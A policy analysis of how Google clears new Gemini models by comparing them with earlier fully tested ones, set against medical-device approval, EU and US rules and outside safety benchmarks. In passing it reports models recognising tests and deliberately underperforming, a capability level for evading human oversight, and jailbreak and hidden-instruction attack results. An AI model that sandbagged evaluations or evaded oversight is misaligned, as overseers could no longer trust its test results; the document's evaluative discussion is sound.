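*A victim of its own progress*, an article about trials of migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo trials. A fixed reference model would serve much the same purpose for AI, and developers could adopt one more easily than drug companies can, because retesting an old model harms no one. Google could even score a version without safety training, as a rough equivalent of the placebo.

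### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

The United States has regulated many medical devices through chains of comparisons since 1976. Under section 510(k) of the main US law on food, drugs and devices, a manufacturer can sell many products by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The FDA may have cleared the older device in the same way, so a chain can stretch back decades without a clinical trial.

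The best-known failure is an artificial hip called the ASR XL, in which a metal ball moved against a metal cup. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route without requiring a clinical trial. In some patients, metal particles from the joint damaged the surrounding tissue. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after data from England and Wales showed that about one in eight needed replacing within five years. Roughly 93,000 patients worldwide had received an ASR hip.

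Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the hip's chain of equivalence back to devices from before 1976. The chain included metal-on-metal designs that surgeons had given up because too many failed. Equivalence to an earlier device was therefore poor evidence of safety, even apart from what the new design changed.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the route in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It concluded that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective, because the FDA may never have assessed whether the first device in the chain was. It recommended replacing the route with a new system, but stressed that it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe.

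The FDA and device manufacturers defended the 510(k) route, which remains in use, arguing that it gets modest improvements to patients without the cost and delay of a full clinical trial for every change. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, examined recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that fewer than 0.5% of 510(k) submissions led to a recall of the most serious kind. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, found that 71% of the devices in such recalls over the same period had come through 510(k). Both figures can be right, because the FDA clears far more devices through 510(k) than through its stricter process. Hall's figure is the better guide to how often a cleared device goes badly wrong, though it misses failures that never led to a recall.

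The comparison with AI is weak, and the differences don't all favour one side. The FDA reviews the evidence for each 510(k) device and can refuse clearance, whereas Google designs the content-safety tests for Gemini, chooses the comparison model and decides whether the result is good enough. But Google can quickly correct or withdraw a model on its own servers, while a patient with a faulty hip needs another operation. Google also runs these tests on each new Gemini model before release, so it has direct evidence of how the model behaves. The 510(k) route is more like Google's practice of clearing some models on dangerous capabilities because they resemble one it has already tested.

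## Can an earlier model's test results clear a new model?

An earlier model's results can justify releasing a new one without full testing if the earlier model was well short of the danger level and the new one has gained little in the relevant skills. Google used this reasoning for three of the five Pro and Flash models it released between February and September 2026. Its case was good in May, weaker in July and weakest in September, when the earlier model had come close enough to the danger level to set off a warning.

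The reasoning applies to severe risks, not to the everyday violations in Google's content-safety tables. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels (CCLs) for cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In an April 2026 update to an older post, Google DeepMind (2025) added lower levels in some domains, called tracked capability levels (TCLs), at which a model could do significant but not severe harm.

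### The argument and its premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Google fully tested an earlier model, which stayed below the CCL.
2. The new model shows no material gain over the earlier one in that domain.
3. The new model is therefore unlikely to reach the CCL.

The argument is strongest when the new model is clearly weaker than the earlier one. In December 2025 Google DeepMind pointed out that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which it had fully tested. If the stronger model couldn't give enough help to someone building a weapon, the weaker one probably couldn't either. When the new model is stronger overall, Google has to show that the improvements don't matter for that risk, which is much harder.

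The first premise fails if the full test missed something. Testers can only try some of the ways a model might cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce an advanced laboratory or a real crisis. A model may also recognise a test and hold back. Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was being tested, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in the CBRN tests. If two models both hold back, comparing their scores won't reveal a gain.

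The second premise can fail because the comparison measures the wrong skills. Google looks for material gains by considering a model's origins, size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. A model could become much better at troubleshooting laboratory work while its coding scores stayed the same. Google may also run shorter versions of its danger tests, which would address this problem directly, but its framework doesn't require them for every release.

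Better tools can also make an old test result out of date. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that one of its newer models scored 12.8% on a coding test with basic tools and 39.0% in Antigravity, Google's own coding environment. If similar tools become available after a full test, the earlier model may be more dangerous than its results suggest, and so may any model Google cleared by comparison with it. Google tries to allow for this by giving models suitable tools and extra computing power during the tests.

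Extra computing doesn't always help. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on hacking with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing on each answer. The model did considerably worse with Deep Think once Google accounted for the cost, and it showed no sign of greater ability even at high levels of computing.

Small gains in dangerous skills can add up, just as small declines in safety can. Suppose each release scores 4 points higher than the one before on a test of dangerous skills, and Google regards a gain of 10 points as material. Google would never find a material gain if it compared each model only with the one before, but it would find a 12-point gain at the third release if it compared that model with the last fully tested one.

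Google's framework requires a new model to be compared with the last fully tested model, which is a strength. Google followed this rule in July 2026, when it compared Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the last model it had fully tested, instead of with 3.5 Flash.

### The safety buffer

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level (CCL) so that it looks more closely at a model before the model reaches the CCL. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the idea with its first framework, promising to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to be warned before a model reached a CCL.

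The buffer is meant to cover models released between full tests. In the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind says that if a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it builds before the next scheduled tests will reach the CCL.

Write a for the alert threshold, c for the CCL, x for the tested model's level and g for the largest gain that any model makes before the next full test. The highest level that an untested model can reach is

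x + g

If x is below a, the buffer is large enough as long as

g ≤ c − a

Suppose the alert threshold is 60 on some scale and the CCL is 80. If the tested model is at 55 and later models gain up to 15 points, the most capable reaches 70, so the buffer is large enough to keep it below the CCL. But if the tested model is already at 72, the same gain takes a later model to 87, which is above the CCL.

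The buffer therefore protects later models only if the tested model was below the alert threshold. Once a model has crossed that threshold, Google can no longer rely on the buffer's original size and needs to know how much of it is left.

The buffer also depends on a forecast of g. If models start improving faster than Google expected, it can test more often or change its alert thresholds. It can also change a threshold after a model has reached it, if it considers the risks acceptable and the model still "distant" from the CCL. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but a threshold that a company can change after a model reaches it is less reassuring to outsiders, particularly if they don't know where it was set.

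### The Gemini sequence in 2026

The dates in the table come from Google DeepMind's index of model cards. The last two columns give the alert-threshold results Google reports in each card.

| Model | Card date | Basis for clearance | CBRN alert threshold | Cyber alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | Full test | Not reached | Reached |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | Comparison with 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests | No result given | No result given |
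| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | Comparison with 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests | No result given | No result given |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | Full test | Reached | Reached |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | Comparison with 3.7 Flash | No result given | No result given |

Google concluded that the two fully tested models had not reached any CCL and that the other three were unlikely to reach one. It also found through extra tests that 3.5 and 3.6 Flash were below the cyber CCL.

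The comparison for Gemini 3.5 Flash was fairly convincing on CBRN risks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had stayed below the alert threshold for those risks, so the buffer was intact. In Google DeepMind's benchmark table, 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on ten of the 13 scores available for both. But it did worse on abstract reasoning puzzles and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, where it scored 40.2% against 3.1 Pro's 44.4%. Its gains were mainly in coding and office work, as Google said. For hacking, where earlier models had already reached the alert threshold, Google ran additional tests instead of relying on the comparison alone.

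The argument was weaker for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind again wrote that the model had no "material increases in performance" over 3.1 Pro in the relevant domains. But 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in the card, sometimes by a wide margin. It scored 49% to 3.1 Pro's 12% on long software-engineering tasks, and 63.9% to 42.6% on a test of machine-learning engineering.

The second result is hard to reconcile with Google's wording, because AI research is one of the domains. Google could reasonably reply that the CCLs for AI research are much more demanding than an engineering test. A model reaches the higher CCL only if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A 21-point gain on the test may leave a model far short of that. In that case, Google should have written that the model had improved but remained far below the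 CCL.

Both comparisons also left out the new tracked levels. Google introduced these levels two months after the 3.1 Pro card, and it mentions only CCLs in the cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash. A developer can't use an older test to clear a model against a new danger level unless the test happened to measure what that level covers.

In August, Google fully tested Gemini 3.7 Flash and got a different CBRN result from the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Gemini 3.1 Pro had given accurate and actionable information, but its instructions for critical stages were not complete enough. Google DeepMind reports that some of the experts who tested 3.7 Flash obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google therefore concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, but placed it below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had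 to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

Google also ruled out the lower CBRN level, the TCL, "with reasonable confidence", because the model lacked the depth needed to complete the most important routes to harm. This seems to conflict with the finding that some experts got useful information for every stage. The TCL concerns attackers with low to medium resources, so both can be true if the experts supplied knowledge that a less skilled attacker wouldn't have. But Google should explain how a model can trigger the alert for the higher level without reaching the lower one.

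The August result does not show that Gemini 3.5 or 3.6 Flash had reached the CBRN alert threshold. The increase could have come entirely with 3.7 Flash, which did better than 3.6 Flash on biology benchmarks. On one set of research tasks, it scored 82.1% against 76.1%. Google could also have changed its tests or the threshold between February and August. Only a full test of the two earlier models could have shown whether they had reached the threshold.

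3.7 Flash's result is some evidence that Google was right to clear its predecessors. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, and the newer model is generally more capable, so if it stayed below the CCL, its predecessors probably did too. If 3.6 Flash had crossed the alert threshold, a full test in July would have prompted Google to examine the risk more closely a few weeks sooner. Google had already strengthened 3.6 Flash's safeguards against CBRN misuse and hacking.

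Gemini 3.8 Flash followed 20 days later. Google DeepMind cleared it by comparison with 3.7 Flash and reports no additional testing for CBRN or cyber risks. This is the weakest clearance of the three because 3.7 Flash had already reached both alert thresholds, so Google DeepMind could no longer rely on the buffer. The clearance depended entirely on the claim that 3.8 Flash had made no material gains, although Google advertised improvements in software engineering, a skill useful for hacking. The short interval does make a large gain less likely.

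Google returned to full testing with Gemini 4 Argon, introduced about four weeks later. Thezvi quotes Google as saying it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the CCLs for cyber risks and biological risks, or the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to evade human oversight. "Unmitigated" means without the safeguards that Google added before release. This is a weaker claim than saying Argon had reached any of these levels.

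Google's models went from below the CBRN alert threshold to possibly approaching the CCL in less than eight months. The early-warning system worked in that Google found the change before it released Argon. But with gains this fast, a result from a few months earlier is much weaker evidence about the next model than it would be in a slower field.

### The companies' rules on retesting

Under its current framework, Google fully tests each new frontier model before the first release outside the company, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It fully tests a later version only if two conditions are met:

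- The version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better than the last fully tested one.
- Google believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

The second condition gives Google a good deal of discretion. Google can skip a full test of a model that is much better than its predecessor if it thinks the model is still far from any danger level. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the April revision an improvement overall but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

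Much also depends on whether a model counts as new or as a later version. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls the model Google announced on 28 October "our next frontier model". On a plain reading of the framework, a model described this way needs its own full test, however much it resembles Argon.

Other companies have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve companies. Most of them set danger levels and compare test results with those levels.

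Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a more precise rule. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic committed to a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with efficiency improvements, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The time limit was useful because it applied even if nobody noticed a jump in capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy around published risk reports in February 2026.

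OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is closer to Google's. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. It covers smaller updates and distilled models (cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones) only if they show an unexpectedly large increase in capabilities. OpenAI also reassesses an existing model when the company changes how people can use that model, for example by releasing its weights (the numbers learned in training). This addresses the problem of better tools more directly than a rule that considers only the model itself.

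All three companies' policies also let them take rivals' models into account. When Google decides whether a dangerous capability is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models have the same capability and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger level without equivalent protections.

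This reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding one more model won't achieve much if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. But if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Several similar models can also create more danger than one, because an attacker blocked by one company can try another.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

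The European Union has a formal version of clearance by comparison. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns "systemic risks", which include CBRN weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

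- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think that the risk has materially increased.

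The reference model must also qualify. Either it was on the market before the code was published, or its developer completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer relying on it must have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable and must know enough about how it works. The code assumes companies have this knowledge of their own models.

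The main benefit for developers is an exemption from independent outside testing for that risk. They must still assess the new model themselves.

The benchmark condition is stricter than Google's rule because, by default, the new model shouldn't score higher at all. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, beat 3.1 Pro on every published benchmark, so whether it could qualify would depend on which benchmarks are relevant to each risk and how large a gain counts as minor. The exception for models that were already on sale is the weaker part of the provision. Like the 510(k) route for medical devices, it allows an older product to serve as the standard even if that product hasn't been through the current assessment.

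### When is a comparison good enough?

The best argument for clearing a new model on an earlier model's results is the number of releases. The main Gemini table in Google DeepMind's index lists 16 model cards that Google published or updated between February and early November 2026, including cards for audio and image models. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. For the full test of 3.7 Flash, Google needed human participants for its manipulation studies and weapons experts to question the model. Repeating that work for every minor variant would take specialists away from the models most likely to be dangerous, and could delay an update that makes a model safer.

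The best argument against relying on an earlier model's results is that the developer decides what counts as a material gain, usually while trying to release the new model. Google has strong commercial reasons to conclude that a new model is much better for customers but no better for attackers. That is sometimes true, but the skills overlap, especially in programming and hacking. If a company publishes only its conclusion, readers can't check what it counted as material.

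Comparison with an earlier model is reasonable when the new model is a minor variant and the earlier one stayed below the alert threshold. Once the earlier model has crossed that threshold, the developer should test the new one directly in the affected domain. Google tested Gemini 3.5 and 3.6 Flash directly for hacking, so a targeted test is practical even when a full one isn't. Google should have done the same for Gemini 3.8 Flash, in both hacking and CBRN.

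## What can outsiders check for themselves, and what can they demand?

Outsiders can notice a decline that a developer reports, and they can run their own tests while both the new model and the previous one are still available. But they can't calculate the developer's violation rates from its published changes alone, and the main disclosure rules in the United States and the European Union don't require companies to publish those rates.

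### The Gemini 2.5 Flash episode

In May 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had done worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's own safety tests. Violations had risen by 4.1 percentage points for text and 9.6 for images. The OECD's entry on the story lists three Persian-language articles, all dated 3 May, from the news agencies ISNA and ILNA and the technology site Zoomit.

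Google deserves some credit for this coverage because it published the two figures, which let journalists report a regression without testing the model themselves. If Google had written only that the two models performed "similarly", as it has about later models, there would probably have been no story.

But no journalist could work out how serious the regression was, because Google hadn't published the violation rate for either model.

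The OECD's AI-generated summary connects the figures with Google's plan to open Gemini to children under 13, with parental controls. The entry lists children as the people affected and psychological harm as one of the risks. It classes the case as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because nobody had reported actual harm. The worry about children was reasonable, but Google's figures couldn't confirm or dispel it, because they combined six kinds of content and didn't show how often a child would come across any of them. Google DeepMind's June card describes assurance evaluations that did cover child safety, but it gives their result only in words.

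The June card's figures for the general release were worse, at 8.7 and 12.9 points. The OECD's entry gives only the preview's figures, so anyone who relies on it will underestimate the decline. Google published the new figures by updating an existing document, which is much easier to miss than a new one. People following Google's safety results therefore have to keep checking old cards for revisions.

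### Testing successive models from outside

A researcher doesn't need Google's prompts to look for a change as large as these. Suppose she writes her own prompts, gives them to both models and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change of D, written as a fraction. If the violation rates are near 50%, where chance has the largest effect, the number of prompts she needs per model is about

n = 3.92 / D²

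Checking a rise of 12.9 points would take about 240 prompts per model, and checking a rise of 8.7 points would take about 520. A small team can manage either. Checking Gemini 3.6 Flash's fall of 1.35 points could take more than 21,000. Outsiders can therefore check the large changes in Google's tables with fairly little work, but most of the small ones would take too many prompts unless the rates are very low or the researcher uses the more precise methods that Wang and Miller describe.

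Her result would apply only to her own prompts. If she found no rise in violations, Google's figure could still be right for Google's test, and she couldn't check that without seeing Google's prompts.

A shared public test avoids some of this duplication. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs one called AILuminate. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the test as covering written English conversations with users who have malicious or vulnerable intent but no more than moderate knowledge. MLCommons gives each system a set of prompts, and specialised grader models flag the responses that are violations.

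MLCommons sums up the result as a grade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku received "Very Good", while Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o received "Good". A grade gives customers some idea of how safe a model is, which the changes Google reports don't. But grades are too coarse to track changes between successive models, because violations can rise or fall considerably without changing a model's grade. These grades are also too old to check Google's recent claims, since Gemini 1.5 Pro came before every model in the Gemini tables.

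AILuminate also applies its own rules. MLCommons counts medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer as a violation, while Google forbids medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. A correct answer about painkiller doses with no disclaimer could fail MLCommons' test and pass Google's, and a false answer with a disclaimer could do the reverse. A new model could therefore improve under one set of rules but not the other.

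Companies can keep their models out of the published results. In its French-language results, MLCommons names three systems that qualified for testing but don't appear: xAI's Grok-3 preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a version of Llama 3.3 from NVIDIA. Each provider had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the results out. Expecting a poor grade is an obvious reason to do this, but a company may have others.

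More recent results show why a single grade isn't enough. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI survey, reports that several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" on AILuminate in normal use, but their defences weakened under jailbreaks. MLCommons is developing a separate jailbreak test that measures how much less safe a model is under attack than in normal use.

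That measure is also a change, and it can mislead in the same way as Google's. Suppose one model's violation rate rises from 2% to 12% under attack and another's rises from 30% to 35%. The second model degrades less, but its violation rate is much higher in both conditions. Readers can avoid this mistake if they also have the results without an attack, and MLCommons publishes grades for the English and French systems it tests.

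Few outside groups have tested successive models from one developer with the same method and published absolute results. The table compares three such tests from earlier sections with the developers' own claims. A higher score is better on the Princeton test and worse on the other two.

| Outside test | Older model | Newer model | Does the direction match the developer's claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
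| FAR.AI: agrees to argue for harmful acts | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: almost every request | No, Google reported fewer text violations |
| Princeton: safety score on the revised airline tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.92 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.97 | Yes, Google reported better safety at both steps |
| Gray Swan: hidden instructions succeed within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | Yes, OpenAI reported greater resistance |

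The Princeton and FAR.AI results cover much narrower behaviour than Google's content tests, so neither is a direct check on Google's figures. Gray Swan's test supports OpenAI's claim more directly, because both companies measured resistance to hidden instructions.

However, the share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18 in OpenAI's test but only about 3 in Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's use of 15 attempts explains little of this gap. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a factor of 3.5. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of attacks. A customer who saw only OpenAI's result would be right to expect an improvement but might expect too large a one.

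OpenAI also published Gray Swan's figures in its model card. When a developer publishes an outside group's results, readers depend on the developer to include the bad ones. OpenAI did include the UK AI Security Institute's unflattering findings about Astra.

A test can also be useful without including an earlier model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents a FAR.AI test that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak (one method that works on many different requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak, and the costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

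Google had written that jailbreak resistance improved between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. FAR.AI's result doesn't contradict this, because the leaderboard doesn't include either model. But it shows how little the claim helped someone worried about misuse, since Gemini could have improved with every release and still be much easier to jailbreak than its rivals.

Outside tests, like the developers' own, can be less reliable when a model detects that it is being tested. Thezvi reports much higher test awareness in Gemini 4 Argon, with mixed evidence about how much it affects the results.

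### When the old model disappears

An outsider can compare two models only while both are available, and Google decides when to shut down the models on its servers. In *Breaking changes migrating from 2.0-flash-lite to 2.5-flash-lite*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer describes using Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to sort uploaded images into categories such as pornography and violence, and then to decide whether a moderator should act. Google was due to shut that model down at the end of March, and the customer reports that the intended replacement seemed unusable for this work, as did the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

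The customer could discover this in time because the old model was still running. They couldn't have learned it from a model card with lower violation rates, because Google's violation rows don't measure whether a model can still examine violent images for someone with a good reason to ask.

Gemini 2.5 Flash later faced discontinuation too. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), a forum thread from July, one customer reported that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on the company's internal tests, even after staff had rewritten their prompts. Another reported the same of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both were concerned about quality rather than safety, but safety researchers also need the old model, especially because it accounts for the largest rises in Google's Flash tables. Without it, outsiders can't test whether the September 2025 update reversed them.

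Outsiders also need access to the version the developer tested. Google DeepMind's June card lists exact version names for its capability tests, such as gemini-2.5-flash-preview-04-17. While a version is available, a researcher can use its name to request the same preview that Google tested. After a shutdown, the name still identifies the version, but nobody outside Google can run it.

After a model is shut down, a researcher who kept its replies can still regrade them with a better grader, check for false positives or count violations by category. But she can't give the model new prompts, try a newly discovered jailbreak or repeat the test to see how much the answers vary. If she saved only the score, she can't reanalyze the replies either. Anyone who wants to compare successive models should therefore test each one before its shutdown and keep the full replies.

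Google does not have this problem, since it can keep a private copy of 2.5 Flash for as long as it likes. Models with published weights are also easier to study. MLCommons rated Google's Gemma 2 9B "Very Good" in English and "Good" in French, and anyone who has downloaded the model can test it again in ten years.

### What the transparency ratings reward

Two well-known ratings score AI companies partly on what the companies disclose about safety tests. Neither has an indicator that clearly distinguishes reporting a rate from reporting a change from the previous model.

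Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Three of these bear directly on safety results:

- Does the developer evaluate the model's risks before release and disclose them at release?
- Does it publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the evaluation?
- Does it evaluate and disclose the effect of its safety measures?

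A table like Google's could earn credit under the wording of the first indicator, which requires a developer to disclose an evaluation but doesn't specify the form of the results. Each indicator also has scoring notes on what satisfies it, and these can be stricter than the question itself. The second indicator is harder to satisfy because a developer has to share its prompts. The third is about the effect of a safety measure, so it is natural to report the change between the model without the measure and the model with it, but the two rates would be more informative.

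Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations, but that the results are of limited use to outsiders because the companies reveal too little about their methods and rarely make the tests reproducible.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is also a good example of how to report a change. It gives the average score as 41 out of 100, 17 points lower than the year before and 4 points higher than in 2023. Because readers get the level as well as the change, they can see that transparency was poor in 2025, not just worse than the year before.

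The fall of 17 points is less certain than it looks, though, for the same reason that Google's changes are hard to add up. Stanford CRFM revised the indicators for the first time in 2025 and deliberately made several of them harder to satisfy. Also, 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM could measure how much of the fall came from the harder indicators by scoring the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 list, an overlap run for companies instead of models.

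The other rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows three companies' grades alongside how each usually reports everyday safety results. "Risk assessment" covers how well a company tests its models for danger, and "information sharing" covers how open it is.

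| Company | Everyday safety results in its model cards | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usually rates for both models | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Usually rates for both models | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Changes only | C | C+ | B− |

Google and OpenAI received the same three grades, although OpenAI's cards reveal much more about how often its models fail. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, so one of them may have marked Google down for leaving out its failure rates. But no indicator covers these rates, so a company that started publishing them might not get a better grade.

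The index judges everyday safety using outside benchmarks, including two from Stanford. This is a sensible way around Google's reporting, because the experts can compare every company's absolute scores on the same test. For much of the rest, the Future of Life Institute depends on published documents and a survey, which only five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

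The institute urges OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make the danger thresholds in their safety frameworks measurable. That would be an important improvement, but outsiders could check whether a model had crossed a threshold only if the company also published the model's score.

### What the law requires

American state laws give outsiders the right to a timely report, which they previously lacked. On 9 April 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. By 17 April, when *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) appeared, Google had published one, weeks after releasing the model.

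California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses this kind of delay. A large developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same time. The duty also applies to a substantially modified version of an existing model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 have matching provisions. The Future of Life Institute sets out what all three laws require the report to summarise:

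- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps that the developer took under its own safety framework.

These provisions require results, but not absolute rates. A summary could apparently meet them by stating that a new model showed no material gain over its predecessor and was therefore unlikely to reach a danger level, which is how Google cleared Gemini 3.8 Flash. The provisions also cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons capable of mass killing. They don't cover the hate speech, harassment and sexual content in Google's everyday safety tables, so Google could leave out figures on those subjects without breaking this part of the laws.

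The EU's Code of Practice goes further on how developers should test. Signatories agree to evaluate what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, using at least state-of-the-art methods. The tests should measure what they are meant to measure, and their results should be reproducible and hold outside the test conditions. A developer that meets this standard must know its models' violation rates, because reproducing a test requires a record of each model's results.

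But the code covers systemic risks, not ordinary offensive content, and the full report goes to the EU's AI Office instead of the public, so the regulator can learn much more than a journalist or a customer can. The code also relaxes the requirement for outside testing of "similarly safe or safer" models. Signing it has not made companies much more open about testing so far. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher for transparency than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

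A draft standard from Shanghai, described by the Future of Life Institute, is the proposal closest to what readers of the Gemini cards need. It covers safety testing for models that handle text, images, audio and video. A developer's final report would have to include quantitative data and case studies, and analyse the false positives and false negatives in its tests. Readers could use that analysis to judge whether a grader had exaggerated a rise in violations, which they can't do for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The draft doesn't clearly rule out a table of changes, since a change is also quantitative data. It isn't binding, and the institute considers its final scope and adoption uncertain.

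Where the law doesn't entitle outsiders to see a model's violation rate, they have to rely on pressure and companies' voluntary promises. A large business can ask for Google's violation rates before it signs a contract, but a parent or an independent researcher has much less leverage. The promises are not very reliable either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have put a lasting replacement in place.

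The accord that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. An auditor with full access to Google's test records could see every violation rate behind the Gemini tables, but the public would benefit directly only if the auditor or Google published those rates.

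## What should a safety report give besides the change?

A safety report should give both models' rates on the same test, with enough detail for readers to judge whether the change is real and whether it matters. Guidelines for reporting medical trials already include a similar recommendation. Medical researchers have also run experiments on how the presentation of a statistic affects people's judgement.

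### Evidence from medicine

The main evidence comes from *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues that combined 35 studies containing 83 comparisons. The review compared relative reductions, absolute reductions (in percentage points) and the number needed to treat, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one more to benefit. If an osteoporosis drug lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%, that number is 20.

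The table shows how these formats compared. The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the first format scored higher.

| Comparison | How well people understood it | How large the benefit seemed | How persuasive it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative v. absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | Little or no difference |

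People found the relative reduction more persuasive than the absolute one, although they didn't clearly understand it any better. If people's ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations means that about 68% of the time, someone who saw the relative figure would be more persuaded than someone who saw the absolute figure. Health professionals were as susceptible as consumers.

None of the studies included policymakers or measured what people did afterwards, and Cochrane rates the overall quality of the evidence as moderate. The finding on perceived size is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.79. But Akl and colleagues also argue against giving relative figures alone on logical grounds, because they don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

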